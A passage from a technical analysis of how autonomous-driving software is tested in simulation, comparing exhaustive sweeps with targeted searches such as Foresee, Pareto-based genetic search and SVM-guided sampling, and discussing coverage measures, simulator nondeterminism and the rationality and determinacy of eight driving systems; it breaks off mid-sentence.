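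The overlap between clips makes up for some of this. A given moment lies in about six of the six-second clips, which makes 24 runs, or in about ten of the ten-second clips, which makes 40. The table shows the chance that at least one run ends in a collision, assuming that the same share of mutations causes one in every overlapping clip:

| Share of mutations that cause a collision | One clip, 4 runs | Six clips, 24 runs | Ten clips, 40 runs |
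|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 21% | 33% |
| 5% | 19% | 71% | 87% |
| 20% | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |

The sweep is therefore likely to find a collision that many mutations can cause but to miss one that needs a nearly exact steering angle. A tester would need 59 runs per clip to have a 95% chance of finding a collision that 5% of mutations cause. The six-second sweep would then take 39 days instead of 64 hours, even by the shorter of the published times.

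More runs wouldn't find failures that need changes the sweep doesn't make, such as adding vehicles, changing the weather or altering the ego vehicle's route. InterFuser also crashed in fog and heavy rain when Naziri and Stocco left the NPCs unchanged, and DriveFuzz, which has a wider choice of mutations, found 33 failures on the sweep's routes. The sweep's total is not an upper bound on the number of failures that need such changes.

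The sweep also covers only 103 routes on one map. The 17 routes that InterFuser failed without mutation may contain further near misses, and Foresee found another 176 collisions with InterFuser on four other maps. A larger set of routes would raise the count, so the total of 271 applies to this set, not to the driving software in general.

### Several collisions from one near miss

Because the clips overlap, the sweep can count one near miss many times. In the invented 48-second drive, a car crosses the ego vehicle's path and is closest at 31.4 seconds. Six clips contain that moment, with centres from 29 to 34 seconds. If a quarter of their 24 runs end in a crash with that car, the sweep records six collisions. If it also finds one collision with the pedestrian at 12 seconds, the total is seven collisions from two near misses.

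A targeted search that causes one crash at each of these moments scores 2 out of 7, or 29%, although it finds both near misses. A search that hits the crossing car three times but never hits the pedestrian scores 3 out of 7, or 43%, although it finds only one near miss.

This makes the 27% and 40% hard to interpret. If all the clips around a near miss were equally dangerous, a perfect forecaster that chose one clip per near miss would find only a sixth of the sweep's collisions with six-second clips and a tenth with ten-second clips. Foresee did better, possibly because a crash is more likely when the encounter is in the middle of the clip, or because Foresee sometimes picked several points close together. The 2024 draft calls these percentages "near-misses coverage", but they are shares of collisions, and the share of distinct near misses could be higher or lower.

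The totals suggest some double counting. In the scenario where other vehicles run a red light, the sweep with six-second clips caused 66 collisions in 14 drives, or almost five per drive, while the forecaster identified fewer than three risky points per drive. Either the forecaster missed many dangerous moments or the sweep hit the same ones repeatedly, and the published totals don't show which.

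Li and colleagues describe a more extreme case of redundant counting in driving tests. Only four of the reported scenarios were distinct. The other 48 differed from them just in objects that did not affect how the ego vehicle should drive.

Grouping the sweep's collisions by drive, NPC and time would give a better count. If two runs from the same drive crash into the same car within a few seconds of each other, they could count as one near miss. Naziri and Stocco have made their data public, so other researchers may be able to do this without running any simulations. This would still be a count of dangerous encounters, several of which can come from the same software fault.

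### The limit moves with the length of the clip

The number of collisions an exhaustive sweep finds depends on clip length, so the six-second sweep does not give the maximum. With longer clips, the number rose from 18 to 46 in the unprotected left turn but fell from 128 to 78 in the scenario with an obstacle after a turn. Taking the clip length that found more collisions in each scenario gives 301 in all, more than the "maximum" from either sweep.

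The left turn may need a longer lead-in. If the ego vehicle starts the clip from a standstill and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 9 metres in the three seconds before the middle of a short clip and 25 metres in the five seconds before the middle of a long one. In the short clip, the oncoming car may have left the junction before the ego vehicle arrives.

Longer clips can also make a crash less likely. The mutator sets the new steering angle at the start of the clip, so an NPC in a ten-second clip may turn away five seconds before the encounter. Both explanations are guesses, but either could explain why one length doesn't suit every scenario. The sweep tried only two lengths, both with the near miss in the middle, so a clip with eight seconds before the near miss and two after might produce other collisions.

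### Different results from the same clip

A strict upper bound also requires a run to give the same result each time it is repeated. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated fixed encounters between vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA and compared the paths. Under some conditions, a road user's path deviated from the average by up to 59 centimetres, whereas they considered up to 1 centimetre acceptable for testing in a city. CARLA stayed within 1 centimetre only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first vehicle collision.

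One possible cause is how game engines handle time. To keep a game smooth on a slow computer, an engine may calculate motion in longer steps. Suppose a simple engine moves a car at its current speed throughout each step, then updates the speed. A car that accelerates from rest at 3 metres per second squared covers 13.28 metres in three seconds with 0.05-second steps, but 13.05 metres with 0.1-second steps. That 23-centimetre difference can change whether two cars touch. A fixed step length prevents this, but the order in which the processor handles parallel tasks can still vary.

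*Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test may pass once and fail the next time. Tests can be flaky even in a perfectly repeatable simulator if the software under test makes random choices. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a lift controller that may send different lifts when the same test is rerun, although the simulated building behaves identically.

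Results can also differ between simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping system failed on a road in two simulators, Donkey and BeamNG, but completed the same road in a third, Udacity. A sweep in CARLA therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the failures that could be found in another simulator.

Naziri and Stocco repeated the sweep three times and averaged the results, so the reported number can be lower than the number of different failures the sweep found. In the scenario with an obstacle after a turn, the average of 128.3 collisions comes from a total of 385. The number of different collisions could be anywhere from about 128, if every repetition found the same ones, to 385, if no two repetitions overlapped.

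Chance collisions can also inflate the sweep's total. At 15 seconds per run, 64 hours allow 15,360 runs. If 0.5% of all runs crashed because of random variation or the restart in the middle of traffic, regardless of the mutation, those crashes would account for 77 of the sweep's 271 collisions but only 5 or 6 of Foresee's 73. Excluding them would raise Foresee's share of the total from 27% to 35%. Running each clip once without mutation would measure this background rate and lengthen the sweep by only a quarter.

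### What only a sweep can reveal

The sweep is more useful as a lower bound. It shows that these 103 drives and two kinds of mutation are enough to cause at least 233 collisions with ten-second clips, counted the same way as Foresee's. Foresee found 94, so it missed most of them. Comparing Foresee with other targeted methods can't show how many it missed. It found nearly three times as many collisions as testing random points did, so without the sweep a reader might think it had found almost all of them.

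The sweep also shows whether a low count is due to a weak search or a lack of collisions. In ten-second clips, Foresee found the fewest collisions in the right turn across traffic, only 5.3, but the sweep found just 6.7 there, so there were few more to find. In the unprotected left turn, Foresee found 14.3 collisions and the sweep found 46.3, so a developer who wants to improve the forecaster should start there.

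A tester could reuse a sweep's recorded runs to grade every targeted method. Each method would choose moments from the original drives, and the tester would look up what happened in the corresponding clips. All methods would then be tested on the same mutations and the same random variation, and the sweep's total would be a true upper bound for each of them. Testing another forecaster would need no further simulation, so the sweep's simulation time would be easier to justify. Developers would still need fresh drives for the final comparison, since a forecaster tuned on the recorded drives might do well only on those.

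### What the sweep says about causes

A sweep also records what happens at moments no forecaster would choose, so it is a good source of data on what leads to a failure. Naziri and Stocco used the sweep to answer the objection that the original drives in their study might have been so dangerous that any method would have caused crashes.

The classifiers trained on the sweep's results used only the shortest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed in the original drive. Their precision (the share of flagged encounters that had led to a failure) ranged from 0.12 to 0.41.

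These figures are hard to judge without knowing how common failures were. Suppose that 20 of 200 encounters led to a failure, and a classifier flags 80 encounters and is right about 16 of them. Its precision is 0.2, but 80 encounters picked at random would include 8 failures on average. If 40 of the 200 had led to a failure, the same precision would be no better than chance. Naziri and Stocco don't give the proportion of encounters that led to a failure, and they don't say whether they tested the classifiers on encounters outside the training data.

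They also list conditions under which failures occurred:

| Scenario | Conditions in the original drive |
|---|---|
| someone crosses in front | more than 150 m apart, time to collision over 1,482 s |
| obstacle after a turn | up to 84 m apart, with a mild difference in speed |
| unprotected left turn | within 3.3 m of each other, with a low relative speed |
| right turn across traffic | time to collision over 30 s |

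Only the left turn fits the usual idea of a near miss. Two road users who are 150 metres apart and would take 1,482 seconds to meet are approaching each other at only about 0.1 metres per second. Encounters at 84 or 150 metres are also beyond the distances that Foresee's forecaster covers, so it would never select them. Some of the collisions that Foresee missed may therefore have been impossible for it to find, however well it ranked the encounters within range.

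The long distances suggest that many of the original drives weren't already close to a crash. But the low precision may have a simpler explanation than the subtle combinations of conditions that Naziri and Stocco propose. The classifier's input describes the original drive, while the failure happened in a mutated clip. If a car passes the ego vehicle at 3 metres, a sharp turn toward it may cause a crash and a turn away won't. Both runs have the same distance, speed and time to collision in the original drive, so no classifier could tell them apart from these three numbers. Adding the steering angle and the new vehicle model to the input would show how much of the uncertainty comes from the mutation and how much from the traffic situation.

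## Precision against coverage

With ten-second clips, Foresee found 40% of the sweep's collisions in roughly a seventh of the runs. Whether that is a good result depends on what the tester wants from the search. Two ratios help to judge it:

precision = failures found / tests run

coverage = the part of a whole that the search reached / that whole

If a search runs ten test cases and nine of them fail, its precision is 90%. If the test space contains 900 test cases that would fail, the search has covered 1% of them. Running more tests usually raises coverage and lowers precision, because a good search runs its most promising test cases first.

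### Coverage of what?

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, the 2021 review of 86 papers, separates three kinds of coverage:

- coverage of the test space, meaning how much of the given range of test cases the search explored
- coverage of the critical scenarios, meaning the share of all dangerous test cases in that space that the search identified
- coverage of the underlying weaknesses, together with the conditions that trigger them, across a whole type of traffic situation or everything the vehicle was designed for

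A weakness here is a gap in the specification or a function that doesn't perform well enough, such as a camera system that loses track of the car ahead in glare.

The three can differ widely. In an invented example, 20 of 100 test cases for a left turn fail. Weakness A causes 18 side collisions, and weakness B causes two frontal ones. Weaknesses C and D show up only in glare and heavy rain, so they go undetected because all 100 test cases have clear weather.

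| Search | Runs | Test space | Failures | Weaknesses | Precision per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every test case | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| only test cases that trigger A | 18 | 18% | 90% | 25% | 100% |
| one test case for A and one for B | 2 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| every test case, with an oracle that misses side collisions | 100 | 100% | 10% | 25% | 2% |

The exhaustive search in the first row finds only half of the weaknesses, and two well-chosen runs find just as many. The last row is based on the review's warning that an oracle misses crashes from the side if it calculates time to collision only along the lane. The review also mentions traffic models that are too simple, such as one where the other car always drives at constant speed. A weakness that appears only when the other car brakes would then never show up, however many test cases are run.

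A tester can work out coverage of the test space from the list of test cases. Coverage of failures and coverage of weaknesses are harder to measure, because they require knowing all the failures or all the weaknesses. The review considers coverage of weaknesses the most important for a safety analysis, but found no explicit measure of it in any of the papers. Some papers assume that failing test cases with similar parameters share a weakness, so a wider spread of failures should reveal more weaknesses. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, though two nearly identical test cases can fail for different reasons.

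Foresee's 40% is an estimate of failure coverage that uses the sweep's 233 collisions as a proxy for all the failures in the test space.

### More points without a loss of precision

Naziri, Stocco and colleagues let Foresee use one, two or four risky points per drive, so their results show what happens to precision as coverage grows. These are the figures for InterFuser with ten-second clips:

| Points allowed per drive | Points used | Collisions | Share of the sweep's collisions | Collisions per point | Collisions per run |
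|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 24 | 10% | 27% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 174 | 57 | 24% | 33% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 274 | 93.7 | 40% | 34% | 8.5% |

Collisions per point is not quite a precision, because Foresee runs four mutated clips at each point and can record a collision in each. The 94 collisions could have come from anywhere between 24 and 94 of the 274 points. With eight mutations per point, collisions per point would roughly double even if the choice of points were no better. The rate per run avoids this problem.

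Either way, coverage roughly quadruples over this range. Precision rises too, because the forecaster's top-ranked points produced fewer collisions each than the lower-ranked ones. With a good ranking, precision would have been highest at one point per drive and fallen as more points were added.

Proximity ranking, which takes nearby road users in order of appearance, shows a small trade-off between precision and coverage. For InterFuser, the first two points per drive gave 19 collisions from 181 points, or 10%. The third and fourth gave 11 collisions from 154 points, or 7%.

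Foresee's precision would also have to fall eventually. At 34% per point, it would need about 683 points, or 6.6 per drive, to find all 233 collisions. If the sweep's total were the limit, any further points would find no new collisions.

In practice, precision would probably start to fall as soon as Foresee used up its own points, and it found only 2.7 per drive. At 30 seconds per run, the stated hours of the ten-second sweep amount to roughly 8,000 runs. Subtracting Foresee's 1,096 runs and 94 collisions leaves about 6,900 runs and 140 collisions, or 2% per run. If a tester doubled the number of runs by choosing further moments at random, the extra 1,096 runs would produce about 22 collisions. Coverage would rise from 40% to 50%, and precision per run would fall from 8.5% to 5.3%. A better forecaster could slow this decline by ranking the remaining moments.

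With six-second clips, Foresee's 275 points took about 1,100 runs and produced 73 collisions, a precision of 6.6% per run. The sweep produced 271 collisions in about 15,000 runs, a precision of 1.8%. That run count is an estimate based on the stated 64 hours at about 15 seconds per run. The conflicting figure of 43 days would imply about 28,000 runs and a precision of 1.0%. The sweep's coverage is 100% by definition, because coverage is measured against the total number of collisions the sweep found.

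### Why the best test cases lie close together

The easiest way to raise precision is to keep testing close to a known failure, and genetic search tends to do this. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue that a popular form of genetic search, which uses Pareto optimization, cannot cover the failures in a test space well.

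Pareto optimisation handles several fitness functions at once, as SimADFuzz does. One test case dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search is meant to move toward the Pareto front, which is the set of test cases that no other test case dominates.

Suppose a run fails if the ego vehicle comes within 1 metre of a pedestrian while driving faster than 1 metre per second. The search looks for small distances and high speeds:

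| Test case | Smallest distance | Speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 m | 1.5 m/s |
| Q | 0.5 m | 2.5 m/s |
| R | 0.6 m | 2.0 m/s |
| S | 0.9 m | 1.2 m/s |

All four fail. P is closer than Q but slower, so neither dominates the other. Q dominates both R and S. The search therefore prioritizes P and Q as seeds for the next generation, although R or S might have revealed a different fault.

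On a chart of distance against speed, the failing results fill an area, but the best trade-offs between closeness and speed lie along one edge of it. With *m* fitness functions, the failures fill an *m*-dimensional region, and the front of best trade-offs has at most *m* − 1 dimensions. Sorokin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the test cases. With *n* parameters per test case, the failing region has *n* dimensions, and the test cases that produce the front form a set with at most *n* − 1. A search that converges on that set leaves most of the failing region untested.

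This explains why such a search might cluster, but it doesn't prove that the search must cover failures badly. The argument is about where the search ends up, but a tester also keeps the failures found along the way. Similar results also don't have to come from similar test cases. If the fitness functions gave every collision the same values, no collision would dominate another, and the best test cases could fill a whole region. Sorokin and colleagues exclude redundant parameters and fitness functions, but that doesn't rule this out. The case against Pareto search therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

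### Coverage Inverted Distance

To compare searches, Sorokin and colleagues first approximate the whole failing region with a reference set, *Z*, of failing test cases. They then measure how far each of these is from the nearest failure in the set *A* that a search found:

CID(*A*, *Z*) = (1 / |*Z*|) × Σ *d*(*z*, *A*), summed over every *z* in *Z*

CID stands for Coverage Inverted Distance, |*Z*| is the number of test cases in the reference set, and *d*(*z*, *A*) is the straight-line distance from *z* to the closest member of *A*. A lower value means better coverage, and zero means the search found every test case in the reference set.

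For example, a test with one parameter, scaled from 0 to 1, might fail at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. One search finds forty failures, all practically at 0.2. The distances from the five failing values to the nearest failure it found are 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, so its CID, the average of these distances, is 0.30. Another search finds only two failures, at 0.2 and 0.8. Its distances are 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so its CID is 0.06.

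Adding a failure to *A* cannot raise the CID, because it can only bring the nearest failure closer. A search that finds many failures should therefore have an advantage, unless they are all in the same place. The result depends on how the tester scales the parameters, since there is no natural way to compare a second of waiting time with a metre per second of speed.

Sorokin and colleagues also describe an earlier measure by Nabhan and colleagues (2019), the share of failing grid points that lie within a fixed distance of a failure the search found. With a distance limit of 0.1, the forty clustered failures cover 60% of the five points and the two separate failures cover all of them. This share is easier to interpret than an average distance, but the tester has to choose the limit.

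### A valet-parking system and a digit classifier

The driving experiment used an industrial system that parks a car without a driver. A pedestrian, hidden at first behind another object, steps out from the right. Three parameters vary: the car's speed (up to 3 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed, and when the pedestrian starts to walk.

Sorokin and colleagues built the reference set by exhaustive search, dividing each parameter into 25 values and running all 15,625 combinations in the Prescan simulator. They give the total time as about 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another, which is 10 or 20 seconds per run. The oracle combined the car's speed with a score for how close the pedestrian was, so it also counted close calls as failures. In total, 558 of the test cases (3.6%) failed under its loosest version, 90 under a medium version, and 62 under the strictest.

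They compared random search with two Pareto methods. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm, here with 40 test cases in each of 50 generations. OMOPSO moves a swarm of 40 test cases through the test space and pulls each one toward the best positions found so far. A third method, NSGA-II-D, changes NSGA-II to produce more varied test cases. It rewards test cases that are far from earlier ones and replaces the worst with random new ones in each generation. They repeated each search of 2,000 runs ten times.

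| Loosest oracle | Failures in one search | Precision per run | Average CID over ten searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| random search | 89 | 4.5% | 0.073 |
| NSGA-II | 429 | 21% | 0.231 |
| NSGA-II-D | 137 | 6.9% | 0.153 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 2.9% | 0.106 |

NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search but had worse coverage. Its failures were close together, and the average distance from a failing test case in the reference set to the nearest failure found was three times as large as for random search. OMOPSO found fewer failures than random search and also had worse coverage, so low precision does not guarantee good coverage.

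The second system was a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The searches bent and shifted the strokes of a handwritten 5 until the network misclassified it. They used 20 different fives and 1,000 tests per search. Random search again covered the failing inputs better under all three versions of the oracle.

Random search had significantly better coverage than the Pareto method in eleven of twelve comparisons (two Pareto methods, two systems and three oracles). The exception was NSGA-II on the valet-parking system with the strictest oracle. Random search still had the better average there, 0.27 against 0.44, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

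NSGA-II-D closed about 61% of the gap between NSGA-II and random search for valet parking and 44% for the digits, but it never overtook random search.

The result is unlikely to be an artefact of the grid, because it also held when Sorokin and colleagues used coarser grids for the parking system, or a different method that places each new reference point as far as possible from the existing ones.

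### How far the result carries

Both test spaces were small, and failures were common enough for random search to find. If only one test case in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random runs would have a 2% chance of finding any failures. NSGA-II might still reach a cluster of failures by following its fitness functions, which would give it better coverage than a random search that found none. The valet-parking results suggest this trend. With the strictest oracle, one random search found only ten failures, and random search's lead in coverage shrank.

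Sorokin and colleagues also didn't look for the causes of the failures. The 558 failing test cases may all come from one weakness, such as braking too late for a hidden pedestrian. In that case, the clustered failures found by NSGA-II would reveal as much as the scattered ones found by random search. Earlier studies that measured diversity instead of coverage have conflicting results. Ebadi and colleagues (2021) found that a genetic algorithm produced more varied failing tests of Apollo than random search did. Humeniuk and colleagues (2023) found that random search produced more varied tests of a lane-keeping system than NSGA-II did.

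CID has a narrow use, as its inventors acknowledge. Calculating it requires an exhaustive search, and a tester who has already run one doesn't need the targeted search. Researchers can use it to compare algorithms on small problems. For larger problems, its inventors suggest using a fast learned model in place of the simulator, or mathematical test functions with an artificial rule for what counts as a failure.

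### Sampling inside the failing region

One alternative is to learn the shape of the failing region and sample all of it, including the interior. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin and Kerscher, 2024), presented at a conference six months before the Pareto preprint, does this with a support vector machine. This classifier separates two groups of points with a boundary, curved if necessary, that is as far as possible from the nearest points on each side. Sorokin and Kerscher wanted to improve on NSGA-II-DT, an older method that uses decision trees to divide the test space into boxes. A box around a curved failing region also includes corners where test cases pass or where nobody has tested.

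Their method starts with 20 test cases spread over the test space and repeats these steps:

1. Select the best test cases so far and run NSGA-II from them for several generations.
2. Label every test case run so far as passed or failed.
3. Train the support vector machine on these labels.
4. Draw 30 random test cases from the region that it predicts will fail, run them, and add them to the collection.

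In the same valet-parking scenario, with about 1,000 runs per search, the method found 93 distinct failures on average, compared with 69 for NSGA-II-DT and 28 for random search.

These numbers don't show that the method covers the failing test cases better. Sorokin and Kerscher counted distinct failures instead of measuring CID. They divided the possible results into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, based on closeness and speed, and treated two failures as distinct if they fell into different cells. A slow pedestrian who starts early and a fast one who starts late may end up equally close to the car at the same speed, so the two failures would count as one although they lie far apart in the test space. The count may also favour methods built on NSGA-II, which optimises closeness and speed.

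The random samples in the fourth step should cover the region around known failures. They can't find a separate failing region that the classifier predicts will pass, so the initial test cases or NSGA-II's mutations must find it.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), which did not test driving software, reports that a search with a reward for diversity matched random sampling's average coverage of 78% and found substantially more failures. Random sampling still covered more on two of the five systems, by 65% to 50% on one of them. The diversity-guided search nevertheless did better overall than NSGA-II-D did on either of its systems, which suggests that a search can combine high precision with wide coverage if it rewards diversity in the right way.

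In *FairTest* (2026), adding a Pareto rule for choosing what to run next raised the number of failures found from 1,046 to 4,523 and coverage from 0.50 to 0.89 for one type of learned player in a simulated predator-prey game. The experiment compared the search with and without the rule, so it doesn't contradict the finding that random search covers more.

Pareto search is a natural choice when the tester wants the Pareto front. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for the smallest input distortions that most damage a system's performance. It recovered the complete front up to 2.15 times earlier than the other methods that recovered it.

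### Which measure for which purpose

A developer who wants a first bug to work on needs high precision, which means fewer runs until the first failure. Foresee finds failures in 6.6% of runs, so it would need about 15 six-second clips on average, or four minutes of simulation once it has the recorded drives. The sweep, at an estimated 1.8%, would need about 57 clips, or 14 minutes. Coverage doesn't matter to this developer, who can stop at the first failure.

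Sorokin and colleagues agree that Pareto search is good at finding a first failure quickly. With the strictest oracle, NSGA-II found its first failure in iteration 3.4 on average, and random search in iteration 10. With the loosest oracle, they report averages of 1.5 and 5, but the 5 is hard to explain. If an iteration is a batch of 40 runs and 3.6% of test cases fail, a random batch contains a failure about three times in four, so random search should also succeed in its first or second batch.

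To check a repair, a developer needs good coverage of the region that used to fail. Precision doesn't help, because a perfect repair would reduce it to zero. If the developer re-runs only NSGA-II's 429 clustered failures and they all pass, the software may still fail elsewhere in the region. Random search's 89 scattered failures are a better check and take about a fifth as many runs. The developer should also re-run some test cases that passed before, because a repair can break something that used to work.

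A safety claim needs evidence about all three kinds of coverage. High precision can also mislead. For example, Foresee's 6.6% is the failure rate among clips that were chosen because they were dangerous and then altered, so it does not measure how often InterFuser crashes in ordinary traffic.

Even perfect coverage of the test space doesn't show how often each situation occurs on the road. A failing region that fills 3% of the test space may need a combination of speeds that hardly ever occurs, while one that fills 0.1% may come up every day. The 2021 review therefore defines risk by the severity of the harm and the probability of encountering the dangerous situation. Some of the papers it covers estimate that probability from records of human driving, but an automated vehicle may drive differently and get into different situations. Since finding every weakness is practically impossible,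 the review recommends continuing to test until the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Judging this requires an estimate of the remaining risk, which precision and coverage don't provide.

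## What a finished search says about untested cases

When a search ends, the developer still has to decide what to believe about the test cases that nobody ran. Suppose 1,000 runs of a left turn have passed. The developer can assume that the software behaves regularly, so that passing a hard test case implies passing the easier ones, but driving software often violates this assumption. Or they can treat the runs as a random sample and calculate how often failures could still occur, but this doesn't work for targeted search because it doesn't choose test cases at random.

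### One hard test in place of many

In the earlier junction example, the ego vehicle could cross safely only if the other car was at least 45 metres away and there were at least 8 metres of free road beyond the crossing. Li and colleagues call such a limiting case a critical configuration. Crossing is easier if both distances are longer.

In 2025, Li and colleagues defined one test case as more critical than another if every safe way of handling it would also be safe in the other. They call a driving system rational if passing a test case implies passing all the less critical ones. A rational system that crosses safely at 45 and 8 metres will also do so at 60 and 20, so the tester doesn't need to run that case. The tester doesn't need to vary the other cars' speeds either, because the most critical lawful case has the approaching car at the speed limit and the car ahead standing still.

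They also call a driving system determinate if, whenever it passes a manoeuvre from one state, it would also pass when started from any state along the way. Determinacy differs from determinism, where the same test always gives the same result. A determinate system may choose between several manoeuvres, but if a tester starts it halfway through one, it must continue as it would have done in the full run.

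Together these properties would shrink the search enormously. Suppose a tester varies the ego vehicle's distance from the junction, its speed, and the distances of the other two cars, with ten values for each:

| Assumption | What the tester still varies | Test cases | Time at 30 s a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four quantities | 10,000 | 3.5 days |
| rationality | the ego vehicle's distance and speed | 100 | 50 minutes |
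| rationality and determinacy | the ego vehicle's speed | 10 | 5 minutes |

In practice the tester would run a few more around each critical configuration, because nobody knows the vehicle's braking and acceleration exactly.

The ten speeds can also cover the speeds between them, provided that a faster start always means an earlier arrival and a longer stopping distance. In the 2024 measurements, Apollo starts 20 metres before a merge. If it starts at 5 metres per second, it takes 2.9 seconds to reach the main road. If it starts at 10, it arrives at 12.1 metres per second and then needs about 23 metres to stop. At a speed limit of 80 km/h, an approaching car covers 64 metres in 2.9 seconds. Passing the tests at 5 and 10 metres per second therefore covers every starting speed in between, as long as the approaching car is at least 64 metres away and the car ahead at least 23. These distance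 requirements exclude some safe cases. For example, a start at 10 metres per second needs only 40 metres to the approaching car. Testing more speeds reduces the number of safe cases excluded.

### Fourteen thousand tests of four driving systems

Li and colleagues first tried critical configurations in 2024 on Apollo 8.0, Autoware and the drivers built into CARLA and LGSVL. For each starting speed, they varied the distances of the other two cars from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40, then added tests wherever the ego vehicle's decision changed from waiting to going.

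| Situation | Test cases | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| merging at a yield sign | 4,687 | 781 | 17% |
| changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% |
| crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% |
| crossing at a traffic light | 230 | 80 | 35% |
| Total | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27% |

Like the 2025 rates, these figures come from tests clustered around the point where it becomes safe to go, and they are not counts of separate faults. In 667 of the lane-change failures, Apollo's software itself failed. LGSVL's driver stopped inside the junction in all 53 of its traffic-light tests.

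The method found failures that a plain grid would miss. On the 40-metre grid, Apollo merging from a standstill waited safely when the approaching car was 80 metres away and merged safely when it was 120 metres away. The method added tests between these distances. At 90 metres, with at least 90 metres of free road ahead, Apollo pulled out just as the other car arrived and hit its side. At 85 metres it waited, and at 95 it merged safely.

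This worked because Apollo's decision changed somewhere between the two grid values. The search does not test between two values with the same outcome, so it can miss a change there. When Apollo approached the merge at 15 metres per second, it mostly went ahead with the other car 65 to 80 metres away, waited at 90 to 150 metres, and went ahead again at 160. The grid revealed the waiting range because it included 120 metres. If Apollo had waited only between 125 and 155 metres, it would have gone ahead at both 120 and 160, and the tester would have assumed that it also went ahead at every distance in between.

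Li and colleagues count this as irrational because Apollo went ahead in a harder situation but waited in an easier one. But they explain the difference by the behaviour of the other car, which Apollo also drove. In both cases the ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road. When the other car was 90 metres or more away, it had time to move sideways within its lane and pass. When it was closer, it didn't have time, so it stopped and let the ego vehicle in. The longer distance therefore changed what the other car did and did not simply make the test easier.

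### Eight driving systems, none of them regular throughout

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), extended the method to InterFuser, TransFuser and two further end-to-end systems, MILE and LMDrive. All four had safety problems, which included accidents and traffic violations. The later comparison of all eight systems looked specifically for rationality and determinacy:

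| Driving system | Unsafe in an easier test after passing a harder one | Determinate when braking |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 3.9% of lane changes | no |
| Autoware | none found | no |
| CARLA's driver | none found | no |
| LGSVL's driver | none found | yes |
| InterFuser | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes | no |
| MILE | 7.3% of traffic-light crossings | no |
| TransFuser | 4.2% of merges | no |
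| LMDrive | 4.9% of merges | no |

Five of the eight systems were therefore not rational, and none was determinate when accelerating. The tests found no such rationality failures in the other three, but this doesn't show that they are rational in every situation. Autoware never changed lanes in any of the tests, so the tests could not reveal inconsistencies in how it changes lanes.

Even percentages this small undermine the inference. If a tester runs one hard test case and assumes that 1,000 easier ones pass, but 5% of them fail, about 50 of those assumptions are wrong. The tester can't tell which, because these failures lie away from the boundary between waiting and going.

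Details that should make no difference can also change the outcome. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. With a second car behind that one, 45 metres from the merge point, it waited until both had passed, although the second car did not prevent it from merging ahead of the first.

The rates for the four modular systems match the 2024 counts, which suggests that both come from the same runs. If so, nearly all of Apollo's 12.7% rate of needless waiting when merging may depend on how the other car behaved, because the stretch from 90 to 155 metres contains about 125 of Apollo's 1,002 merging runs, or 12.5%. Apollo would still count as irrational because of its lane changes.

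The 2025 table lists a failure rate of 61.2% for Autoware at junctions with yield signs, which also looks like a mistake. In the 2024 counts, Autoware completed 61.2% of its runs safely (520 out of 849) and failed the other 38.8%. The lowest failure rate among the systems at these junctions is therefore probably 38.8%, not 47.5%.

### Starting halfway through a manoeuvre

At a constant braking rate, a car's current speed determines how much farther it travels before stopping. A car that slows from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. When its speed has fallen to 15 metres per second, it has 22.5 metres left to travel, the same distance it would need if it had started braking at that speed.

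Apollo doesn't brake this way. It needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 20.4 of those metres remain when its speed has fallen to 15. But if a test starts at 15 metres per second, Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop. With an obstacle 25 metres ahead at that speed, it would stop in time if it had slowed from 20, but hit the obstacle if the test had started at 15. The gap grows at higher speeds. Apollo needs 26 metres more to stop when a test starts at 27.5 metres per second than when it has slowed to that speed from 30, and Autoware needs 22 metres more.

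This happens because Apollo builds up its braking gradually. By the time it has slowed from 20 to 15 metres per second, it is already braking hard, whereas a new test started at the same position and speed begins with no braking. Some of the inconsistency may therefore arise because the description of the state leaves out deceleration, and a test that also restored it might give consistent results.

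A similar mismatch can cause a crash in a situation that the driver had previously handled safely. CARLA's driver crossed a junction safely when it started at 5 metres per second with another car 27.6 metres away. After 2.7 metres it was driving at 6.3 metres per second, and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly those values, the driver accelerated more gently and collided with the other car.

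This gives a reason why restarting a drive halfway could cause some of the crashes in Foresee's clips. All three systems that Naziri and Stocco tested with Foresee (InterFuser, TransFuser and Apollo) lack determinacy.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design driving systems to be rational and determinate. For braking, it is enough that the next speed depends only on the current state, not on how long the manoeuvre has lasted. They find it hard to imagine how to guarantee rationality in an end-to-end network, but a tester can still use rationality as an oracle. If the software passes a hard test and fails an easier one, the two results show a problem even if the tester doesn't know the exact critical distances.

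### A thousand runs without a failure

Statistical reasoning needs no regularity in the software, but it does need a random sample. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all pass is

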